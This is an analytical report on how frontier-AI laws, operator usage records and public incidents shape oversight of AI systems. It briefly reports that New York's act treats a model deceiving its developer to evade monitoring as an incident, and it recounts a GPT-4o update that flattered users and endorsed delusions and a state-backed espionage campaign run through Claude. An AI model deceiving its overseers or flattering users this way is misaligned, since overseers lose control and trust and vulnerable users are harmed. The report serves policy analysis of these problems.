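New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation in New York is 0.01% of that revenue, while the DSA allows fines of up to 6%, or $600 million.

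Not all summaries of these laws are up to date. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists more than $100 million in compute costs as a further test for New York, but the amended text does not include it.

The duties attached to each kind of trigger also address different harms. OpenAI's duties under the DSA concern harms that grow with the number of users, such as those to children and elections. The New York act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Such a disaster does not require many users, so the lawmakers were sensible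 not to rely on a user threshold.

### What the laws require when a system stays in-house

Kwon and Casper make the most careful comparison of how these laws treat internal deployment. They read four frameworks as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice (a voluntary guide to compliance), SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill before the US Congress). For each, they asked whether its duties cover a system that is never released outside the company, whether the required checks keep up with changes to that system, and what officials would learn about it. They found gaps on all three counts in all four frameworks. Their evidence is the frameworks' wording, so it covers companies' duties but not how well companies comply.

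The gap in scope differs by jurisdiction. The EU act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment, but exempts systems made and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a company speeding up the development of its commercial models should not qualify for that exemption, but nobody has tested this. California and New York ask large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", and neither law defines "extensively". The federal bill imposes duties on developers whether or not they release anything, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

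The second gap arises because internal systems keep changing between assessments. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must update its report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through new tools or more inference compute. California and New York combine quarterly summaries with update criteria that each company writes for itself. Under both approaches the developer decides which changes matter, so it could judge many small changes one at a time and call each immaterial.

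Officials get most of their information from the company itself. The table lists the main duties that apply to a system with no outside users. It adds Illinois, which passed its law after Kwon and Casper finished writing.

| Framework | Does internal use count? | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, but untested | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents |
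| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential risk summaries every three months; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours; also registration, renewed every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | As in New York; also an independent audit report each year from 2028 |
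| Federal bill | Yes, but the ban applies only on release | Code, training data and weights, if officials ask for them |

A company in California with a powerful model and no outside users must still report the model's risks to the state, so isolation does not put a large system beyond the law. But the state receives only a summary. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York gives officials the underlying test data or a way to verify what the company has written. In New York, the summaries are also exempt from public-records requests. The state's annual reports, which start in 2028, will contain only anonymised incident totals.

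Under the New York act, a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident only if the theft results in death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts as an incident, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. For an internal system, someone in the company has to notice the deception first and then judge how serious it is.

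Some of these gaps are defensible. When engineers use a model to write the code for its successor, they are both using a finished tool and running an experiment. Regulating every experiment would burden ordinary research, but if all research were exempt, companies could avoid the rule by calling anything an experiment. Detailed reports could also leak trade secrets. Kwon and Casper take both problems seriously, but they note that officials in other high-risk industries verify confidential information without publishing it.

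A law could instead apply when a company relies on a system for important work, or when the system has access to sensitive infrastructure. These tests follow the risk closely, but officials would depend on the company to admit that it had met them. A threshold for cumulative inference compute, the total computing used to run the system, would be harder to evade, but it might cover a harmless system that is heavily used and miss a dangerous one that rarely runs.

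### Changes since January 2026

New York's amendment does not invalidate Kwon and Casper's comparison, because the provisions they describe, including the registration duty, match the amended text. The definitions were last revised on 3 April 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has gone further on verification by requiring audits. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before final passage, requires the developer to give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted copies of what it has published. Under that version,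 neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The audit covers how the developer handles internal use as well as its public releases.

This annual audit addresses the lack of independent checking that Kwon and Casper found in California and New York. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and a company with a weak framework could pass because the auditor judges whether it has followed the law and its own framework. Still, an outsider would review documents about an isolated system every year, even if no user had complained.

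### Applying the triggers to four types of system

The next table shows how the triggers apply to the hosted chatbot, the internal frontier model, the open-weight model and the small private model. It assumes that the first three took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, though some popular models took fewer.

| Type of system | EU user threshold | China's public-service rule | Compute thresholds |
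|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot with hundreds of millions of users | Yes, if it fits a DSA category | Yes, if offered to the public in China | Yes |
| Frontier model that only its developer uses | No | No | Yes in the three states, with full duties only above $500 million in revenue; probably in the EU |
| Open-weight model that many people have downloaded | Not for private copies | Only for services that offer it to the public in China | Yes for the developer; generally no for people who run copies |
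| Small private model | No | No | No |

The hosted chatbot comes under every kind of trigger. Lawmakers have made a large number of users a ground for supervision, so the chatbot's reach gives the authorities legal power as well as information. This strengthens the public-use form of the claim, at least where such a law exists. Oversight of the internal frontier model depends entirely on the compute thresholds, because neither the DSA nor China's measures would give an official any reason to ask about it.

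With open weights, the law can apply to the developer but not to most of the copies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under the New York act. The status of a company that retrains such a model is less certain, because the act counts the original training run together with later changes but does not make clear whether the original run counts when somebody else carried it out.

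None of these triggers covers a small private model. It has no public users and used too little compute, and its owner may have no revenue. Some laws still apply, since fraud and hacking are crimes whatever software the criminal uses. The EU AI Act also has rules that depend on purpose, so a company that uses even a tiny model to screen job applicants can have duties under it. Those rules apply from the first day, but officials can enforce them only after learning that the model exists.

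## Records of use: what operators see and what reaches the public

Laws with user thresholds treat a large number of users as a reason for supervision. Heavy use also produces records, because every question to a hosted chatbot, and every answer, passes through its operator's servers. The operator can therefore see a great deal, but outsiders learn only what it shares. Open-weight models that people run on their own machines have no operator to keep such records, so the evidence in this section concerns hosted models.

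### How an operator studies millions of conversations

If a person spent one minute on each conversation and worked 2,000 hours a year, a million conversations would take more than eight years to read. Operators therefore use AI models to do the reading. Anthropic's Clio, which the company presented in December 2024, is an early example. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from this kind of analysis, describes how it works:

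1. A model reads each conversation and notes what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. The system puts similar requests into groups.
3. It deletes groups that contain only a few conversations or users, for instance fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A model checks the summary of each remaining group for personal details and grades it from 1 (names or locations appear) to 5 (only general details).

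Clio's original design also arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. They see topics and totals instead of individual chats.

The privacy protection is imperfect. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, acknowledges that personal details could get through several stages if those stages fail in the same way, which seems possible when language models both remove the details and check the results. Totals can also expose a community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic's remedy is to run its own regular audits of the system.

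Deleting small groups protects users, but it also hides rare behaviour. One of Anthropic's usage studies covered a million conversations from February 2026, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A minimum of 50 conversations per topic would remove any topic that came up less than once in 20,000 conversations. Conversations about planning a serious crime could easily be that rare. Published topic lists are therefore a poor place to look for dangerous misuse, and operators search for it separately, account by account.

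### What the usage studies contain

Anthropic publishes its usage studies as the Economic Index. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had its model Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user wanted help with work and whether Claude succeeded. Each edition drew on a seven-day sample until the June edition, when Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling some conversations every day, which lets it follow use hour by hour.

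Some of the results are unsurprising. People asked for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal matters made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and almost 50% at weekends. Conversations most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

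How much people delegate to AI systems matters more for governance. In Anthropic's ordinary chat product and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its programming tool, the median session that produced one contained a single human instruction. A regulator worried that people are handing decisions to machines would want to know this but would struggle to learn it from complaints, because users who are happy to delegate have no reason to complain about it.

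Anthropic also linked usage to about 9,700 survey answers, sampling up to 20 sessions from each person. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The company's data on software that calls Claude automatically excludes requests that arrive through other companies' services.

These studies give outsiders a detailed picture of what people ordinarily ask one company's AI, Claude, to do. But they were designed to study the economy, and they contain very little information about whether anyone came to harm.

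### Rare cases among hundreds of millions of users

Heavy use also lets an operator measure how common a rare problem is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated the share of users who showed signs of severe distress in a given week. The Decoder converted the estimates into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

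| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

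The rows overlap, because one person can show several of these signs, so adding them up would overstate the total.

A small study could easily miss rare harms. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 50% chance of including none. A sample of a million would include about 700. A company whose 2,000 employees use an internal model would expect one or two such people in a week, far too few to measure a rate or tell whether a change to the model had helped. Wide use therefore lets an operator learn things about rare harms that it could not learn from an isolated system.

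A bigger sample does not correct errors in how conversations are classified, though. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used an automated system to flag conversations. Because these conversations are so rare, even a small rate of false alarms distorts the count. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are at risk. A system that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 1,900 people, and more than half would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease. A company that knows its error rates can correct for them, but the post does not give the rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the true number might be from 1.2 million. Errors can also go in the other direction. OpenAI said in another post that ChatGPT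 had sometimes failed to block harmful content because its classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

The figures also do not show how many people ChatGPT made worse. In any population of 800 million, some people will be suicidal in a given week, whatever software they use. Measuring the chatbot's effect would require comparing users with similar people who do not use it, and the records contain only users.

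In response, OpenAI retrained the model. It estimated that responses falling short of its own standards became 65% less common in conversations about suicide and about 80% less common in those showing emotional reliance. In a test using deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses met the standard, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians OpenAI recruited compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from an older model, GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

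This is good evidence that an operator can find a rare problem in a hosted model and reduce it for everyone, but much weaker evidence about how many bad responses remain. OpenAI published only the 65% reduction, not the starting rate. If 10% of responses were below standard before, 3.5% still are; if 1% were, 0.35% still are. Error rates from the difficult test cannot settle this, because OpenAI warns that they do not represent ordinary traffic. The company also expects to change its measuring methods, so future figures may not be comparable, and an authority could not rely on the published numbers to tell whether the problem was shrinking from year to year.

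### A spying campaign and who heard about it

Operators also look for deliberate misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and investigated. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002, was using Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

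During the ten-day investigation, the company closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity. The announcement does not give the campaign's start date, so readers cannot work out how long the misuse went on before the company first suspected it, which is the most important interval for judging detection. It also omits which authorities the company told and when.

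Anthropic found the campaign because the attackers were working on its servers, and it could shut them out for the same reason. Its account mentions no press coverage or public complaint. The case is therefore evidence that hosting a model lets an operator control its use, which would also be true of an operator with few customers. A large customer base may pay for a bigger team of investigators, but it also gives an attacker more traffic to hide in. Anthropic says it can see only the use of its own models, so a group that divided its work among three companies' models would leave each company with part of the evidence.

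The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. A reader without access to the logs could not have known which version was right.

Anthropic has since published more about misuse, including an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. If the number doubled the next year, readers could not tell from the count alone whether misuse had doubled or detection had improved.

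Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse and weapons development. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report to 10 September. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so they don't show how common misuse is. It shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", a judgment left to Anthropic.

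Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic attributes the absence of hacking cases to the extra safeguards on these models. It may well be right, but a list of detected misuse would look the same if the people misusing the strongest models were better at avoiding detection.

All of this could have happened without any law requiring it. The incident-reporting rules in California and New York focus on catastrophic risk, so a spying campaign that causes no deaths might not qualify. Authorities may therefore still depend on the operator to report such a campaign voluntarily.

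### How much companies publish

If heavy use of AI systems led to more public knowledge about that use, the companies with the most users should publish the most about it. The best available test is an annual scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. It used 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company disclosed, from its training data to its number of users. Seven companies submitted reports about their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

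The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The drop exaggerates the decline, because the researchers made some questions stricter and replaced many others, leaving only nine of the 100 unchanged. The low scores for individual subjects are more informative. Companies earned on average 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, which includes who uses the model and through which products. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Anthropic earned 60% of the usage points and OpenAI 20%. Google and Meta, whose products reach billions of people, earned none.

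Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high overall as those that also serve consumers directly, and the two that focused on consumers scored lowest. The pattern is weak, since it covers only 13 companies and Amazon, which sells to businesses, scored no better than many others. But it runs against the claim that heavy use by the public makes AI systems easier to govern. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risk and so demands information before buying. A few thousand business customers with lawyers may therefore get more information from a developer than hundreds of millions of app users do.

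A developer can score high without knowing much. The index gives a company credit for admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, two of the top scorers, disclosed that they lack information about how intensively their customers use their models and for what. In such cases the customers, who may number in the thousands, hold the records of use.

A more recent review, the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), examined more than 150 documents about 13 providers. It was produced by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition whose members include AI companies. The report found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers do report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of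 misuse is unknown. The report also observes that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information to officials in private. Officials could then know much more than the public does, though they would still be relying on the companies' own accounts.

Independent researchers have some access to models but little to records of use. Five of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored said they gave outside researchers free credits to run their models. Researchers can use these credits to put thousands of questions to a model and study the answers, but they cannot see what other people asked it or what happened to those people afterwards. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they offered more specialised access. The EU's Digital Services Act should let approved researchers request data about ChatGPT.

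### What it would take to check the figures

Some business customers buy access on terms under which the operator does not store their conversations. An automated filter can still stop a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators cannot later reconstruct a pattern that took weeks to emerge. These customers have good reasons for this, such as handling medical or legal files, and an authority that abolished these terms would increase oversight but reduce privacy.

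Even where records exist, they are hard to check from outside. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose that estimate is correct and the company's system catches 90% of real cases. An auditor could test for false alarms fairly easily by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. Missed cases would be harder to find because they would amount to only 0.015% of users, or about one in 6,700. Finding ten of them by random sampling would mean reading the chats of about 67,000 people, nearly all of whom had given no reason for review.

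The auditor could reduce that number by concentrating on conversations that the system had almost flagged, or by running a separate classifier on the operator's servers and reading only the cases on which the two disagreed. Both methods require access to the raw records. None of the published studies gives outsiders that access, and having more users does not provide it. A regulator with the power to demand access could use the same methods on the logs of a system that only the developer's own staff use.

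## Case reports: AI products used by the public

Unlike usage records, which show a problem as the operator sees it, case reports start when outsiders find out about it. The first five cases here concern hosted products, so in each, one company could change what every user received. They differ in how long the change took and who made the company act.

### Italy takes ChatGPT offline

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI later confirmed that users might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The company traced the bug to an open-source software library and fixed it the same day. The bug may have exposed the data of 440 people in Italy.

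Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened its inquiry into OpenAI after learning of a data breach from press reports. OpenAI had reported the breach on 23 March to the Irish authority, because it was about to open a European office in Dublin. It assumed that the Irish authority would inform the Garante, but this had not happened. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined the company, points out that the Irish authority had no jurisdiction over OpenAI at the time.

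On 30 March the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, according to AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there the next day. By then the regulator's concerns went well beyond the bug. OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, and the regulator saw no legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT also made false statements about real people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it.

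The objection about training data is useful evidence that AI systems are easier to govern once the public uses them. OpenAI had collected the data and trained the model while the system was still isolated, well before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The regulator stepped in 120 days after the launch.

On 11 April the regulator set nine conditions. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of them, which included a clear privacy notice, a question about age, and ways for people to object to the use of their data or have false information corrected. It also had to run an information campaign by 15 May and submit a plan for verifying ages by 31 May. In its press release, *ChatGPT*, Garante Privacy promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the April deadline. OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had made the changes, and ANSA (2023) reported that ChatGPT was available in Italy again.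 That was 29 days after the order and 39 days after the bug.

The changes left some problems unsolved. The regulator had asked for a way to correct false statements about people, or to delete the data if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI answered that it was still researching correction and offered people a form and an email address. In November 2023 it said it corrects errors where it can, for instance through further training, and otherwise keeps the personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. Withholding the information may satisfy the person concerned, but the error stays in the model.

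The information campaign also went badly. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without first agreeing the content with the regulator, which objected strongly. For age checks, OpenAI hired an outside company, Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, or check an identity document or credit card. OpenAI introduced this system only for users in Italy. The Italian regulator had obtained a safeguard for its own residents, but OpenAI was free to leave users in other countries without it.

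### The fine and the court

In December 2024 the regulator announced a fine of €15 million, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. It had taken the decision on 2 November, 19 months after the order. The fine came to about 1.6% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover and had three parts:

- €9 million for failures on transparency, the legal basis for training, and age checks
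- €5.68 million for not carrying out the information campaign as ordered
- €320,000 for not reporting the breach to the Italian regulator

ChatGPT's popularity increased the penalty. The regulator treated the violations as more serious because the service had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and because the training data might include information about anyone in the country. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer product. The regulator replied that the law protected people's data from the start, whether or not the product succeeded.

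OpenAI never had to pay the fine. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025, on condition that the company provide a financial guarantee. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company with a single European office deals mainly with the authority of the country where that office is. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin office on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Italian regulator had opened formal proceedings. The court held that the Italian regulator should then have handed the case to Ireland, as other national authorities had done with theirs (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

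ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats the annulment as a procedural defeat with the practical effect of a defeat on the merits. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, which counts one fine issued and none still in force. That is fair as a description of the fine, but the judgment annulled only the 2024 decision. OpenAI had made its main changes by April 2023, under an emergency order, and the court noted that the GDPR still allows any national authority to take provisional measures when the need is urgent.

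The regulator in this case found it easier to change the product than to penalize the original conduct. It got a popular product withdrawn within a day and changed within a month. But nearly three years after the order, no penalty for the original conduct was in force, even though the product's operator and the regulator's objections were known.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Many users complained. Some reported that it had endorsed delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

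By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and paying users were due to follow later that day. The episode lasted five days, and no authority ordered the withdrawal. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

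Users' feedback had also helped cause the problem. In training, OpenAI rewards answers that score well on several measures, and for this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery, and that other changes in the update had contributed.

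Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, although none measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released it.

A small user trial missed the fault, but full public use exposed it within three days. One likely reason is that flattery is pleasant in a single answer and becomes tiresome or disturbing only over many. OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Another likely reason is that a small trial may include very few people who bring a delusion or a reckless plan to the chatbot. Expert testers had already warned of the fault, but the company acted on their warning only under pressure from public use.

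OpenAI went back to the previous version, which was a very easy repair. This did not settle the wider problem, since the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. These commitments were voluntary, and no authority had set a deadline for them.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

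Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also answers posts on his social network X. In late December 2025 X made it easy to edit posted pictures with Grok. Users began asking it to undress women, and in some cases children, and the results appeared in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

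Governments reacted within days:

- **2 January 2026:** India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images. French ministers referred the matter to prosecutors.
- **8 January:** The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.
- **9 January:** X limited image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers.
- **10 and 11 January:** Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok.
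- **12 January:** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation.
- **14 January:** California's attorney general opened an investigation. X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whoever asked.

The first restriction was weak because anyone who paid could still make the images on X. The second restricted the function itself and came 12 days after India's notice. Reuters journalists who tested Grok some weeks later still obtained sexualised pictures of people, even after telling it that those people had not consented. Malaysia and Indonesia had lifted their blocks by early February, after X gave them assurances.

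It is hard to say who forced the change, because none of the investigations had reached a finding by 14 January and users, campaigners and politicians were all complaining at once. The national blocks were real sanctions, but they covered only two of X's markets, and X applied the second restriction to users everywhere. The prospect of further blocks and large fines probably mattered much more than the existing orders.

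The pictures were unusually visible because Grok posted them where anyone, including the victims, could see them. Someone who makes the same picture at home with an open-weight model leaves no public trace until they share it. Even in Grok's case, changing the product could not remove copies that people had already saved.

### Chatbots and minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. On 22 October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of them. He had died that February. The company immediately announced additional safety measures, and in November the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry into the service, according to Diritto.it's *Character.AI, multa del Garante per i dati dei minori*.

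The largest change took another year. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 on 25 November, 399 days after the lawsuit. By then other families had sued and American officials were investigating, so the company faced several kinds of pressure. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with the Florida family, so no court will decide in that case whether the chatbot caused the death.

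The Garante ended its inquiry on 3 July 2026 by fining Character.AI €158,000. Its staff had opened an account giving their age as 15, although the company's minimum age for European users was 16, and the new profile was public by default. According to Giornale di Brescia's *Il Garante Privacy sanziona Character.AI per 158mila euro*, the company must make its age checks work, stop blocked minors from trying again, and make minors' profiles private by default. It must report back within 120 days of receiving the decision, so the deadline is no earlier than 31 October 2026.

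The Garante criticised Character.AI for being late to appoint an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of companies with no office in the EU. Such companies have no lead authority in another EU country that could take over a case, which may explain why the Garante could decide this one after losing the one against OpenAI.

On 26 August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California filed a similar lawsuit against OpenAI. Their son had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he died in April. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. On 11 September the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to supply information about their chatbots' effects on children. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit.

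Parental controls help only if a parent knows about them and the teenager agrees to link the two accounts. They don't help a teenager who does not mention being under 18 or whose parents are not paying attention. In January 2026, OpenAI began a wider rollout of software that estimates users' ages, almost three years after the Italian regulator demanded age verification.

In both cases the public did not learn of the harm for months, although the product was famous. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, but the others could not see this boy's conversations, and his parents found them only after his death. The lawsuit alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of his messages. If so, the company had evidence of the harm well before the public did.

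### The intervals compared

The table shows the number of days from the first public sign, which for the two lawsuits is the filing date. The sign in the Grok case emerged over several days, so its figures are approximate.

| Case | First public sign | First official act | Main change in the product | Days from sign to official act | Days from sign to change | What stayed unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
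| ChatGPT in Italy | 20 March 2023 | Order, 30 March 2023 | Offline 31 March; back with changes 28 April | 10 | 11 to withdrawal, 39 to return | Correction of false statements; information campaign |
| GPT-4o update | Complaints, 25–27 April 2025 | None before the rollback | Previous version restored by 29 April | None | 2–4 | Sycophancy in general |
| Grok images | Late December 2025 | Indian notice and French referral, 2 January 2026 | Limit on editing pictures of real people, 14 January | About 2–5 | About 14–17 | Ways around the limit; images already in circulation |
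| Character.AI | Lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Italian inquiry, November 2024 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, 25 November 2025 | 10–39 | 399 | Reliable age checks |
| ChatGPT and teenagers | Lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | US request for information, 11 September 2025 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 | 16 | 34 | Teenagers without linked accounts |

Italy in 2023 is the only case in which an authority clearly forced the change. The regulator issued an order, and the company withdrew the product until it had met written conditions. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update under public pressure alone. Companies made the other changes under pressure from a mixture of lawsuits, press coverage and official inquiries, and no final ruling had required any of them. The Italian decision of July 2026 imposes binding duties on Character.AI, but the company had already made its main change.

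The GPT-4o correction was the fastest and the only one made without an authority, but it is weak evidence that authorities slow corrections down, because the other corrections took more work. OpenAI had a previous version of GPT-4o ready to restore. It had to write notices and build forms to return to Italy, and Character.AI had to give up part of its business. The companies' interests also differed. An irritating chatbot drives customers away, so a company has a reason to fix it quickly, but it has less reason to act when teenagers cannot stop talking to a character, because their use is good for business until someone sues.

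A quick repair can still be a poor one. X took about ten days to first restrict Grok, and the restriction solved little. The Italian order set out nine written demands, so the regulator could check OpenAI's answers against them and name the one the company had handled worst. After the GPT-4o rollback, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own description of what it had fixed.

All these cases come from the news, so the table omits faults that users never recognised and faults that they reported without effect. The fault in the GPT-4o update came close to going unrecognised, because the people who tried the update before launch liked it. A slightly less flattering version might have stayed in place for months. The intervals therefore measure how quickly popular products change after a problem becomes public, and are not an average for all problems in those products. A comparison with isolated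 systems would also need the intervals for those systems.

### Taking a system away

In every case so far, the company either changed the product and kept it or withdrew it for a few weeks. Collingridge's dilemma and platform power should matter most for permanent withdrawal, since people may have come to rely on the product by then.

The number of people who use an AI product is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to about 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. Cyber Security 360's *ChatGPT Enterprise e IA generativa in azienda* cites an OpenAI report that counted more than seven million paid employee seats, with licences for the Enterprise version up about ninefold in a year. These figures measure exposure, or how many people a fault could reach. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as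 someone who cannot do their job without the chatbot, and a company may pay for seats that its staff hardly use.

People's reactions to losing a system are better evidence of dependence. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others missed its warmth and described it as a friend. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users could keep GPT-4o, and within a week it was back on their menus.

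In April 2025, users' complaints helped get OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. In August, OpenAI withdrew a later version of GPT-4o, then brought it back after users complained. Public pressure can evidently help remove a bad update or reverse a withdrawal, but it follows what users like, which is not always what is good for them.

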